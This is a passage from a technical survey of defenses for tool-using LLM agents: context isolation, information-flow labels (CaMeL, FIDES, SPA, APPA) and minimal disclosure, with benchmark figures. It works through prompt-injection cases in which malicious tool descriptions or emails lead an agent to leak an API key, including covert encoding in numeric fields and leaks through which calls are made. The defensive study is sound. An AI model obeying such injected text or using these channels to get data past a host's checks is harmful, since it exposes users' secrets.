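| Several applications that exchange data | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s |

Wu and colleagues emphasize that isolation added less than 30% to the time for 75.73% of the queries. However, 62 of the 103 queries needed at most one application, and those that needed several took about twice as long on average. A sample of the queries cost 1.85 times as much to run with isolation. The tests used GPT-4, which is long out of date, so the ratios are more useful than the absolute times.

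### One context per tool call

IsolateGPT matched the shared system's accuracy on tasks from the LangChain framework but did much worse on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work. When Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested it there with GPT-4o-mini for *AgentSys*, it blocked every attack but completed only 6.25% of the tasks when nobody was attacking. They attribute the low completion rate to IsolateGPT's rigid execution paths. They are unlikely to have misused the system through unfamiliarity, since Ning Zhang is an author of both papers.

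Their own system, AgentSys, creates a new context for each tool call:

1. The main agent chooses a tool and declares which fields it will accept, such as a list of amounts in the form of numbers. It must do this before it reads any of the tool's output.
2. The tool runs, and its raw output goes to a new worker agent. The worker does not receive the user's request or the earlier conversation.
3. The worker extracts the values and returns them in JSON, a structured text format.
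4. The main agent adds the returned object to its context, and the system discards the worker's context.

The full system also checks any call by a worker that would send or change something. If the check fails, AgentSys removes suspicious instructions from the tool's output and tries again.

| Setup, with GPT-4o-mini | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 63.54% | 30.66% |
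| IsolateGPT | 6.25% | 0% |
| AgentSys, separate contexts only | 56.10% | 2.19% |
| AgentSys, full system | 64.36% | 0.78% |

Separate contexts alone stopped more than 90% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but the task completion rate fell by about seven percentage points. One reason fewer attacks succeeded is that injected text no longer stays in the main context. In unprotected four-step runs, an injection in the first step succeeded 60.53% of the time, compared with 15.38% in the second and 5.88% in the third. These rates come from GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, and may not hold for current models.

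The attackers in this study could plant text in a tool's output but could not alter the tool itself, so the results do not cover a converter with a malicious description. The main agent would read that description and might declare a text field for the invoice message, then copy the contents into its call to the converter. The check on returned values is also loose, because the main agent accepts any valid JSON object, and a text field in it can still carry an attacker's words.

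### Subagents in current products

Some agent products already use separate contexts, mainly to save space. *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) describes Claude Code's subagents, each of which has its own context window, system prompt and restricted set of tools. *SmoothAgent* (2026) explains that a subagent starts with its system prompt and an instruction from the main agent, instead of the main agent's context. The model has to process this new context before the subagent can act, which causes a delay.

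Subagents separate contexts, but information can often leak between them unless the host restricts the messages they exchange. The main agent writes the subagent's instruction with its full context available, so it could include an API key. The subagent's answer can bring private data or injected text back into the main context. Jing and colleagues describe how a compromised agent can pass malicious instructions to others through such messages, and how shared memory can preserve those instructions.

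Isolation also depends on which tools each subagent can use. If only one subagent can use the mail server, the messages can stay out of every other context. A subagent with access to both the mail server and the converter has the same problem as an ordinary agent with one context.

### What strict isolation costs

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, measured how isolation between MCP servers affects security and usefulness. They compared three rules for moving data from one server to another:

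| Rule | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No isolation | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| The user approves each flow between servers | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| No flow between servers | 8.7% | 61.8% |

User approval roughly halved the attack success rate and lowered the task completion rate by 6.8 percentage points. The strict rule stopped most of the remaining attacks but lowered task completion by another 25.6 points, because it also blocks legitimate work. For example, an agent could not read a configuration file with one server and then use it to query a database with another. It also could not do the invoice task, which requires passing the amount from the mail server to the converter. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) likewise describes context isolation as effective but notes that it makes combining information from several sources harder.

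Maloyan and Namiot also tried instructing the model not to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation. This lowered the attack rate only from 61.3% to 47.2%, so it was much less effective than a rule enforced by the software.

These figures are rough guides at best. The experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which newer models have since replaced. The paper analyzes "v1.0" of the MCP specification, but MCP identifies its revisions by date and has no such version. It also reports that AttestMCP, its proposed extension with signed messages, cuts attacks between servers to 8.7%, but that result is for strict isolation. AttestMCP's default is user approval, for which the paper gives a figure of 31.7%, assuming that users read each request carefully. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that people may habitually click "Allow".

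AgentSys lost far fewer tasks when it used only separate contexts, but the two studies differ in their attacks, tasks and models. Rashidi finds that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark. Wen and colleagues' rerun of IsolateGPT is one exception.

### Users and organizations

When many customers share one server, its operator has to keep their data apart, because a host on the user's side cannot. The *MCP Top 10*, a list of security risks from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, covers this problem under MCP10, "Context Injection & Over-Sharing". The list, which is still in beta, uses "context" broadly to mean prompts, retrieved data and intermediate results that agents or sessions may share. If this shared context lasts too long or its scope is too wide, one user's data can reach another user.

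Microsoft's *MCP10*, a guide to the same category, describes two companies that share a server. A sales representative at Company A asks for a summary of pending deals, and a fault in the server stores the data under Company B's session. Later, an employee of Company B makes an unrelated request and receives Company A's customer names and prices, even though nobody has attacked the server or manipulated a model.

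Microsoft recommends that servers store temporary data under a key with three parts,

`tenantId:userId:sessionId`

where a tenant is one customer organization. The data should expire after a short time, such as 30 minutes, and the database should use the same divisions. A filter for personal data can serve as a last resort, but it cannot reliably determine whose data it is. Since the July 2026 revision of MCP removed sessions, a server could use a task or handle identifier as the third part.

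A flaw of this kind affected Asana, a project management service, in 2025. Asana released its MCP server on May 1 and discovered on June 4 that users might have been able to see other organizations' data, apparently since the release (UpGuard, 2025). The data could include project details, comments and uploaded files, and Asana estimated that about 1,000 customers were affected (Security Boulevard, *SaaS Security Alert*, 2025). UpGuard found no indication that attackers had exploited the flaw or that other customers had viewed the data. Asana kept MCP access off until June 17 and reset all connections, so users had to reconnect manually (SANS, *NewsBites*). A container or a separate context on a customer's computer would not have prevented the exposure, because the error was in Asana's server.

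Agents that serve several people can also leak one person's data to another. Pirch and colleagues had one user give an agent a secret and another user ask for it. All four agents disclosed the secret in at least one of up to three attempts. With GPT-5.5, IronClaw returned only a redacted version, but OpenClaw still disclosed the secret. A separate conversation store and workspace for each user would remove the need to rely on the model to withhold one user's data from another.

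### The invoice task with one context per server

Suppose the host now gives the mail server and the converter a context each:

1. The mail context contains the request for invoice amounts, the mail server's tool descriptions and the three messages, including the API key.
2. The model working in this context returns three numbers to the host.
3. The host adds them and places the total and two currency codes in the converter's context.
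4. The model working in the converter's context reads the converter's description and writes the call.

If the description includes a request for the source text, the model cannot comply because its context contains no message. The description also cannot lead the agent to email the invoices to the converter's author, because it is not in the mail context. Both attacks worked with a shared context.

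The attacker's remaining target is the channel between the contexts. In IsolateGPT, each application supplies the formats for requests to it, and Wu and colleagues assume that someone reviews these formats. If the converter's developer adds a text field called `source` and the host accepts it, the model in the mail context may fill the field with a whole message, and the API key then reaches the converter despite the separate contexts.

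The format limits how much a channel can carry. If it allows N different messages, one message can carry at most

log₂ N bits.

A text field of 1,000 characters, each from a set of 64, can carry 6,000 bits, enough for many keys. An amount from 0.00 to 999,999.99 has 10⁸ possible values and can carry about 26.6 bits, so an attacker would need at least five amounts to extract a random 128-bit key. The converter's author could still do this by emailing the user a message that tells the model in the mail context to encode parts of the key as invoice amounts. The host can make this harder by limiting the number of calls and using ordinary code to check that each amount appears in a message.

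Other tasks require the host to send a tool more data. If the user asks for a translation of an invoice, the translation server has to receive text that may include the client's name and the API key. The host cannot determine from the format alone which parts the server is allowed to receive.

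## Labels that track where data may flow

Information-flow control attaches a label to every piece of data and checks the label before the data goes anywhere. If the host has labeled the invoice messages, it can determine whether the converter may receive something taken from them. It could not determine this from an argument's format alone. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of information-flow control in 1976, and several research groups have recently adapted the method to language models.

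### Confidentiality and integrity

A confidentiality label can be a set of permitted recipients. When a model or program combines two values x and y, the result may go only to recipients permitted for both:

R(x, y) = R(x) ∩ R(y).

For example, if A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text derived from both. Before each tool call, the host applies the same rule to the arguments a₁ to aₙ. It allows a call to tool t only if

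t ∈ R(a₁) ∩ … ∩ R(aₙ).

If the tool passes data on, as an email tool does, the set must also include everyone who will receive the data.

An integrity label records whether an untrusted person could have influenced a value. Anything derived even partly from untrusted data is untrusted. A host can use these labels to allow a bank transfer only if both the payee and the decision to pay come from trusted data.

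Data can be trusted and confidential, like a password the user typed, or untrusted and public, like a stranger's comment on a website. An integrity check can stop the comment from triggering a transfer, and a confidentiality check can stop the password from reaching the converter. Costa, Köpf and colleagues point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) that a confidentiality check limits the damage from prompt injection but does not prevent it.

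A host can require a call that sends data out to pass both checks or only one. *Flowsh* (2026), which describes a command shell for agents, explains that if passing one is enough, data can go to a recipient outside its permitted set as long as nothing untrusted influenced the decision to send it. Researchers call this robust declassification. It lets a user send a private file to a new colleague without changing any labels.

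This option is risky if the attacker is a tool's author, because many designs count tool descriptions as trusted. A description like the one in the WhatsApp attack could lead the model to send the chat history to the attacker, and the host would treat the decision as the user's own. If the host required both checks, the confidentiality check would still block the message.

### The invoice task with labels

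Suppose the host labels everything from the mail server as readable only by the user and that server. It also treats the messages as untrusted because anyone can email the user.

| Data | Permitted recipients | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | user, mail, repository, converter | Trusted |
| The three messages, including the API key | user, mail | Untrusted |
| The total, 2,500 | user, mail | Untrusted |
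| `USD`, found in the messages | user, mail | Untrusted |
| `EUR`, taken from the request | user, mail, repository, converter | Trusted |

The total inherits the restriction on the messages it came from. For the call to the converter, the host computes

{user, mail} ∩ {user, mail} ∩ {user, mail, repository, converter} = {user, mail}.

The converter is not in this set, so the host blocks the call. It would also block a call containing the API key or a whole message, even if the converter's description had led the model to include either one.

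The labels now block the user's own task as well as the attack. To complete the task, the host needs a declassification rule written by the user or an administrator. Once per request, the rule could release one amount below a million and two official currency codes to the converter. The total and `USD` would then have the set {user, mail, converter}, and the host would allow the call. The messages and the key would keep their original set, so the host would still block a call with an extra text argument containing the source message.

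The rule also limits how much an attacker could hide in the permitted values. The amount can carry 26.6 bits, and two codes from a list of about 180 add only 15 more, so together they are far too small to hold the key.

The total remains untrusted after declassification because a stranger could have sent a false invoice. This does not matter for a currency conversion, but the host should not let the agent pay that amount without asking.

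### Why labels spread

In the example, each value has its own label. An ordinary agent cannot keep these labels separate, because the model reads the whole context before it writes anything. The host has to assume that every part of the context influenced the output, so the output may go only to recipients allowed to see everything in the context.

The context is therefore at least as restricted as its most restricted part, and it can be more so. If the agent reads private code from the repository after the mail, the set becomes

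{user, mail} ∩ {user, repository} = {user}.

The agent can no longer call any tool, even to send the mail server a word the user typed. Integrity labels spread in the same way, since one stranger's email makes the whole context untrusted. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove in *APPA* that such a label can only become more restrictive. With four possible recipients and two levels of trust, it can change at most five times.

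This problem is called label creep, or label explosion in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026). Dividing the work among several agents with separate contexts reduces it. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this with random tasks of 4 to 20 tool calls and measured the share of calls that ran with a sensitive label. The share fell when they added agents, connected them more directly or gave the sensitive tools to only a few of them. However, the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents.

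No arrangement eliminated label creep, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need declassification. Their simulation ran no language models and assumed that agents never forget what they have read. The result follows from the label rules and does not measure how often real tasks fail.

Another approach is to estimate which inputs influenced an output and keep only their labels. *Sightline* (2026) tests this on attacks from AgentDojo. Its method removed more unnecessary labels than most alternatives, and an integrity check based on the remaining labels blocked all 34 attack calls. But if the estimate misses an influence, the output loses a restriction it should have kept.

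Most designs instead keep restricted data out of the main model's context. They use four techniques, often in combination:

- The model writes its whole plan before it can read any untrusted data.
- A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted data.
- The host stores tool results in variables and gives the main model only their names.
- The agent reads the data in a temporary copy of its context, called a branch, and the host discards the branch afterward.

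A variable is like a placeholder, but it can hold a result of any size, and the host checks the variable's label whenever the model uses it.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines planning in advance with a second model. Simon Willison had proposed the division between two models in 2023 under the name Dual LLM. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL works:

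1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It does not see any tool results.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from a text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns a value in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it.
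5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the tool, its arguments and these records, and allows or refuses the call.

For the invoice task, the program might be:

```python
total = 0
for message in mail.search("invoice"):
    total += ask_reader("What is the amount?", message)
print(converter.convert(total, "USD", "EUR"))
```

Here `ask_reader` calls the quarantined model, so the invoices can have different layouts. A malicious email could make that model return a false amount but could not add a step to the program. If the converter's description had led the privileged model to pass whole messages to `convert`, the records would show that the converter is not allowed to read them, and a suitable policy would block the call.

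A fixed program alone does not prevent every attack. If the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him a message, an attacker can post a false address there. The program will then run as planned but send the message to the attacker. CaMeL is meant to detect this by recording that the address came from an untrusted source.

The original CaMeL work left a formal treatment for later. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) has since modeled the design in a small formal language and proved noninterference. Noninterference means, roughly, that changing data a recipient is not allowed to see does not change what the recipient can observe.

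*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reran CaMeL on 105 AgentDojo attacks, and none succeeded with any of the models tested. None succeeded with the data-flow checks turned off either, so dividing the work between two models was enough to stop these attacks, and the test does not show how much the checks add. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that strict policies in systems such as CaMeL and FIDES lowered task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

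*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports that CaMeL's programs cannot define their own functions and that a value loses its records once it enters a model's conversation. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing Python with a purpose-built language that is easier to check. CaMeL also detects a forbidden step only when the program reaches it, after all the earlier calls have run. The extension by Nikolaou and colleagues checks the program before it runs and asks the model to repair it if necessary.

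### FIDES

Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, developed FIDES for agents that choose their next step after each tool result. The host keeps a label for the main model's context and protects it as follows:

1. When a tool returns a result, the host compares the label of each field with the label of the context.
2. It adds a field to the context if this would not make the context more restricted. Otherwise, it stores the field in a variable and adds only the variable's name.
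3. The model can use variable names as arguments. The host inserts the values after the model has written the call and then checks all the labels.
4. If the model needs information from a variable, it can send a question to a quarantined model and specify the format of the answer. The answer goes into a new variable with the same restrictions.
5. The model can also open a variable and read it. The context then takes on the variable's label, which may block later calls.

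An answer's label can include its format. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, so a policy can let the main model act on it even if it came from an untrusted email. A free-text answer could contain new instructions, so the policy can treat it more strictly.

Costa and colleagues show that label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take two versions of the stored data, d₁ and d₂, that differ only in secret values. If g is the combined effect of a particular sequence of tool calls, then

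d₁ =ₗ d₂ implies g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂),

where =ₗ means that an observer who can see only the public data cannot tell the two apart. The result assumes correct labels and a model that always gives the same output for the same input. It covers data that moves through arguments and results, but not what an observer could learn from the choice of calls. FIDES also treats the model as trusted, so its labels do not restrict what a model provider receives.

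In the AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With label checks, none succeeded against the ordinary agent or FIDES. Without them, FIDES let through 21 attacks because nothing stopped the model from opening a variable and following the instructions inside. FIDES's main contribution was to recover some of the tasks that the checks had blocked:

| Tasks completed without an attack | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
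|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES did worse on travel tasks, where the policies allowed many tools to run in an untrusted context and GPT-4o had trouble using variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, though both models are now long out of date.

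The test also made labeling easier than it would be in practice, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. The zero therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not whether a host could assign the right labels without knowing the attacks.

### SPA

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, August 2026) extends planning in advance to agents that keep results between requests. Its example is an agent that saves an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. If an attacker put a false account number in the invoice, the attack may have no effect until the agent pays.

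1. The planner reads the user's request, the list of tools and short descriptions of saved results. It writes one complete plan from six kinds of step: retrieve a saved result, call a tool, question a quarantined model, display something, choose between branches and repeat.
2. A checker works through the plan before any tool runs and calculates the label of every value.
3. If any tool call breaks a rule, SPA rejects the whole plan and does not let the planner try again.
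4. Otherwise, an interpreter runs the plan exactly as written.
5. SPA saves the results with their labels. Later planners see descriptions of them but not their contents.

SPA ranks data by sensitivity and trust instead of listing recipients. With C for confidentiality and I for integrity, data may flow from a source s to a destination d only if

C(s) ≤ C(d) and I(d) ≤ I(s).

Data may flow to a destination only if the destination is cleared for data that sensitive and the data is at least as trusted as the destination requires. Girrens and Wang give these rules and an algorithm that checks them, but no theorem about the system as a whole. They assume that the user's request is honest and that whoever installs SPA has set the policies correctly.

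SPA was tested with GPT-5.4-nano on AgentDojo and on a version modified for the study to divide each task into several requests. Each setup was tested against 949 attacks.

| Test | Labels | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| AgentDojo | On | 29.0% | 0% |
| Several requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

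Planning in advance appears to have stopped almost all the attacks, although the tests had no unprotected agent for comparison. The labels prevented the last four attacks on AgentDojo (three unauthorized transfers and a password change) but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. About 53% of runs ended because the checker rejected the plan, usually for passing untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted input. At least two of the successes in the bottom row are scoring errors, because SPA had rejected those plans.

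A malicious tool description can still mislead a planner that reads it. SPA has an optional mode in which the planner invents the tools it needs and the host then matches them to real ones. In this mode, task completion without labels fell to 14.1% because about three quarters of the runs failed at the matching step.

SPA has no step that releases data to a less protected destination. It would reject the invoice plan unless its operator cleared the converter for everything as sensitive as the mail. That clearance would also let the API key reach the converter. Girrens and Wang suggest that labels for individual fields, separate requirements for each argument and limited exceptions could recover some of the lost tasks.

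*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents a system that checks the integrity of each argument separately. For example, an untrusted error log can supply the path of the file to repair, once trusted code has checked that path. The log cannot choose the tool or mark a change as approved. In 400 runs on programming tasks, the agent completed 231 safely, and untrusted data was never observed to gain authority it should not have had.

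### APPA

APPA lets an agent continue after a check has blocked it. Kravchenko and colleagues keep the usual agent loop and add a check before and after every tool call. Before the call, the host calculates the label the context would have afterward. Checking only the current label would allow a tool to read a confidential document and email it in a single call. After the call, the host checks the actual result before the model reads it.

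If a call fails the first check, reading more data cannot help, since the label can only become more restrictive. The host instead looks for a permitted remedy:

- The agent can complete a required earlier step, such as logging a legal review.
- An authorized person or program can approve this exact call once.
- Trusted code can remove the sensitive parts of the data.
- The agent can read restricted data in a branch, so that the main context keeps its label.

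A branch starts with a copy of the main context and its label. The label cannot be less restrictive, or the agent could use the branch to remove restrictions on data it had already read. In the invoice task, the main agent would specify in advance that the branch must return an amount within fixed limits and a currency code from a list. The branch would read the emails and return those two values. The host would check their format and discard the branch, including the API key and any instructions in the emails.

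The format check does not declassify anything. A separate rule, set by whoever installs APPA, decides whether the amount may go to the converter and whether the host should treat it as trusted. Discarding a branch also does not undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

Kravchenko and colleagues prove that work in a branch leaves the main context's label unchanged until the branch returns a value. They also prove that a model an attacker fully controls cannot get a blocked call through unless a registered authority has the power to approve it. The proofs assume that tools are correctly described and the checking and cleaning code has no errors.

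The researchers tested APPA with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. No attack succeeded in 720 runs on AgentThreatBench, a public benchmark, and the agents completed 64.2% to 76.7% of the tasks, depending on the model and instructions. No attack succeeded in 600 runs on Bench-Corp either, a set of 20 office scenarios the researchers wrote themselves, and the agents completed 87% to 91% of those tasks. With enforcement turned off, 30.0% to 39.5% of the Bench-Corp attacks succeeded.

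The remedies helped the system complete many more tasks. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the full system completed 88.0% of the Bench-Corp tasks, compared with 56.5% without branches and 35.0% without the function that carries out remedies. FIDES completed 36% to 46% and let through 26% to 35% of the attacks. However, Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the policies for FIDES, and these did not cover many of the rules that Bench-Corp tests, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a well-configured FIDES would perform.

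AgentDojo was left out because current models resist its attacks without any protection. GPT-5.6 Luna did not follow the injected instructions in any of 160 unprotected runs on the office tasks. An attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo with a recent model is therefore weak evidence that a defense works.

### Who assigns the labels

Labels help only if they are correct, and most data arrives without any. Costa and colleagues suggest deriving an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, although the email may have been shared more widely. A host could also start with a default that restricts all data to the user and the server it came from, as in the invoice example. This would be safe but would block many legitimate transfers, and someone would have to write a rule for each exception. A malicious server should not be able to choose the labels for its own data, whether or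 not the protocol has a field for them.

APPA lets operators add labels gradually. A result from an unlabeled tool gets the label "unknown" and can be used freely until a sensitive call depends on it. Trusted code must then determine the real label, and if it cannot, the host blocks the call. A system could also mark a document as trusted after a scanner finds no injection in it, but Costa and colleagues warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantees.

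### Plans that depend on the data

An agent cannot plan some tasks until it has read the data involved. If the user asks it to complete the tasks on a to-do list, the plan depends on the list. Costa and colleagues report that the right tool calls or final answer depend on the data in more than 40% of AgentDojo's banking and messaging tasks, but in only 5% of its office tasks.

A program with branches can handle choices that the planner foresaw. For example, it can branch on a quarantined model's yes-or-no answer about whether an email contains a meeting request. *Language-Based Agent Control* goes further and lets the agent that reads untrusted data keep its tools, because labels restrict how it can use them after reading that data.

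These methods do not solve the hardest cases. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what an attacker wants the agent to do. The label shows that the file is untrusted, but not whether the user would agree with its contents, so the usual solution is to ask the user.

### Approval fatigue

People asked to approve too many actions start approving them without looking. Labels can reduce the number of approval requests, because the host needs to ask only about calls that fail a check. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals that agents running o3-mini needed for the AgentDojo tasks they completed. An ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action averaged 48.2 approvals per run of the benchmark. Adding labels reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8.

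Their own system, Prudentia, gives the model the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without any user approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the ordinary agent. It can also ask the user to vouch for data once instead of approving each action. For an email that requests ten actions, the user answers one question instead of ten but has to judge the whole email correctly.

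Prudentia does not offer the same shortcut for confidential data. Kolluri and colleagues argue that whether to release private information depends too much on the situation, so the user should approve each call. They assumed that users always decide correctly and did not test real people.

### Leaks through the choice of calls

An agent can reveal a secret without putting it in an argument. Suppose a malicious email leads the agent to call the converter with the number 1 only if an invoice is overdue. The argument contains nothing from the mail, but the converter's author learns whether the invoice is overdue. Explicit secrecy does not cover this leak. Costa and colleagues accept it because preventing it would essentially mean forbidding any call with publicly visible effects once the agent had read something secret.

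SPA closes part of the gap by adding a decision's label to every step that depends on it. If a plan calls the converter only when an invoice is overdue, the checker treats the call as if it contained mail data and rejects it. The same rule applies to repetition, because converting each invoice separately would reveal how many there were, even if every amount were public.

A plan that always makes exactly one call avoids both leaks, since the converter receives a call whatever the messages contain. The converter can still learn something from timing, which the guarantees of FIDES and APPA do not cover. It can also learn something from a missing call if the plan stops because the agent could not read an invoice.

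## Disclosing only what a tool needs

In the invoice task, a declassification rule let the converter receive an amount and two currency codes. Somebody first had to decide that the converter needed only those three values. That decision applied minimal disclosure, the principle of giving each recipient only the data its part of the task requires. Minimal disclosure matters even when a tool isn't malicious, because models often include more data in a call than the tool can use.

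A disclosure is minimal if the tool can do its part with it but not with anything less informative. A weather service needs only a city, so a street address is more than the minimum. This definition does not specify how good the tool's result has to be.

### Least privilege, secrecy and redaction

| Idea | What it limits | In the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal disclosure | What a recipient learns for a given task | The converter gets an amount and two currency codes |
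| Least privilege | What a party may do | The mail server's token can read mail but not delete it |
| Secrecy | Who may know a value at all | Only the people who use the API key may know it |
| Redaction | Which known patterns stay in a text | A filter removes the key but leaves the client's name |

*Enterprise-Grade Security for the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Narajala and Habler, 2025) applies least privilege by recommending short-lived access tokens with the narrowest permissions a tool call requires. Such a token can prevent a mail server from deleting messages, but the server can still return a whole message when the task needs only one number from it.

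Redaction fails when the sensitive fact is only implied. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the weather near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer center in New York. The agent sends the weather service the center's name and full address. A filter for personal data would not flag a hospital's name, even though this hospital's name suggests that the user has cancer.

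### Contextual integrity

A currency converter should not receive the client's name from an invoice, even though the name is not a secret. "Privacy as Contextual Integrity", a 2004 article by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum in the *Washington Law Review*, presents a theory that covers such cases. It holds that sharing information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from.

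*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes an information flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the transmission principle (the condition under which sharing is acceptable). A postal address is appropriate in a delivery order but not in a request for product support. In the invoice task, the user could appropriately send the client's name to a bookkeeping program, but sending it to the converter changes the recipient and the purpose, which makes the flow inappropriate.

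A tool may also need information that it should not have. An insurer's tool might need something the user told a doctor in confidence before it can quote a price. *The Claws in Plain Sight* therefore requires a disclosure to be appropriate for the recipient and necessary for the task.

A host cannot apply this standard with one fixed list of sensitive values. *Say Something Else* (2026) points out that a detail someone would tell a close friend may be risky to tell a manager and unnecessary to mention when looking for housing.

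### Where to cut the data

There are three points at which less data can move:

1. The server returns less to the host.
2. The host or the model lets less into the context.
3. The model writes less into a call, or the host removes data before sending it.

Removing data earlier keeps it from more recipients. If the mail server returns only the invoice amounts, the API key cannot reach the model, its provider or any other tool. If the host instead removes the key from a call to the converter, the key is already in the model's context, and the model may include it in a later call. But removing data early requires someone to know in advance what the task will need. The mail server's developer would have to offer a tool that returns only amounts, and that tool would be useless to a user who wants a summary of the messages.

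At the second point, placeholders and code execution can keep values out of the context. An early design, AirGapAgent (2024), filtered the user's data before the agent could access it. The agent's choice of source also matters. *PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 55 tasks that each lacked one fact. The agent could get the fact by asking the user, looking at a public page or opening a confidential record, and all three gave the same answer. For an airport pickup, for example, the user's travel account contained the terminal along with passport details that the task did not require.

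Biéchy and colleagues tested five open-weight models, which opened the confidential record in 30% of runs on average, and in 45% when the user could not answer. Instructing the models to protect privacy lowered the 30% only to 28.9%. Labeling each source by how intrusive it was lowered it to 22.7%, and doing both lowered it to about 15%. They did not test the leading commercial models, which may behave differently.

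### Limits inside a database

A database can limit access to specific rows and columns. An administrator can create an account that reads only the `amount` and `currency` columns of an invoice table, and only the rows that belong to Ana. Whatever the model requests through that account, it will not receive a client's name. Column limits do not help if the table stores each invoice as a single block of text.

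They also fail if the server logs in with too powerful an account. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined 254 public MCP servers for SQL databases. For 207 of them (81.5%), the setup instructions called for more authority than the code appeared to use. Forty-seven called for root, superuser or all privileges, although 31 of these only read and inserted data. When several servers share an account, the database cannot distinguish them and applies the same limits to all.

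Ma and colleagues' system gives each server process a maximum permission level (read, write or administer) and blocks any operation above it before it reaches the database. It added an average of 28 microseconds to a query and lowered median throughput by 13.6%. This enforces least privilege but doesn't minimize disclosure, because a read-only server can still read every row and column that the database allows its account to read.

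### Typed and free-text arguments

At the third point, the tool's input schema determines how much the model can disclose. A narrow schema for the converter could look like this, with the list of currencies shortened:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "amount": { "type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 999999.99 },
    "from": { "enum": ["USD", "EUR", "GBP"] },
    "to": { "enum": ["USD", "EUR", "GBP"] }
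  },
  "required": ["amount", "from", "to"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The last setting rejects any argument that the schema does not list. The host has to check the call against the schema before sending it, because the converter could only check data it had already received. The host should also round the amount to cents, since a number with unlimited decimals could encode text.

One more line among the properties undoes most of this:

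```json
"notes": { "type": "string" }
```

| | Typed fields only | With `notes` |
|---|---|---|
| What the task needs | 2,500, `USD`, `EUR` | 2,500, `USD`, `EUR` |
| What the model can add | Nothing that passes the check | A whole message, including the client's name and the API key |
| Capacity with a full currency list | About 42 bits | Thousands of bits |
| What a privacy check involves | Comparing values with types and lists | Understanding a text |

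The model may fill in `notes` to be helpful, even if the field is optional and its description isn't malicious. Such fields are common. Shayesteh and Wilson examined 2,344 tool specifications for OpenAI's custom GPTs and found that 36.9% had at least one field that accepted loosely constrained text, such as `query`, `notes` or `context` (cited in Fu and Fu, 2026, *ArguShield*).

Typed fields can collect too much as well. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025) discusses websites that offer tools to agents in a browser. A shop's search tool might reasonably take a dress size and a price. If it also has fields for age, pregnancy and location, an agent that knows these facts may supply them, and the shop can build a profile of an anonymous visitor.

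Some fields are necessary but accept more detail than the tool needs. The weather service requires a location, so a host cannot simply delete it. The software that Li and Xu built rewrites such values. It can delete a field, make a value more general, replace it with an invented one or shorten it. It decides what to change from the tool's schema and from rules for common kinds of tool, such as reducing a weather location to a city. Separately, it calculates a privacy cost for each call, which measures how much unnecessary data the call exposes:

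cost = Σ S(p) × E × N(p).

For each sensitive item p that the software detects, S is its sensitivity from 1 to 4, and N is 1 if the tool does not need the item and 0 if it does. E reflects trust in the recipient, from 0.2 for a program on the user's device to 1 for an outside company without a contract. In the weather example, the hospital's name counts 4, and the street address and postal code count 3 each, for a total of 10. After the software shortens the location to "New York, NY", the total falls to 0.

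Across 307 tool calls by three models from 2024, rewriting the arguments reduced measured disclosure by 81% to 92%, and all the arguments remained valid for their tasks. For 25 MCP schemas without special annotations, the reduction was 79%. The real reduction may be smaller, because the formula for disclosure counts only items that the software detects, and in one test the software detected only 43% of direct identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers.

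### How much agents disclose

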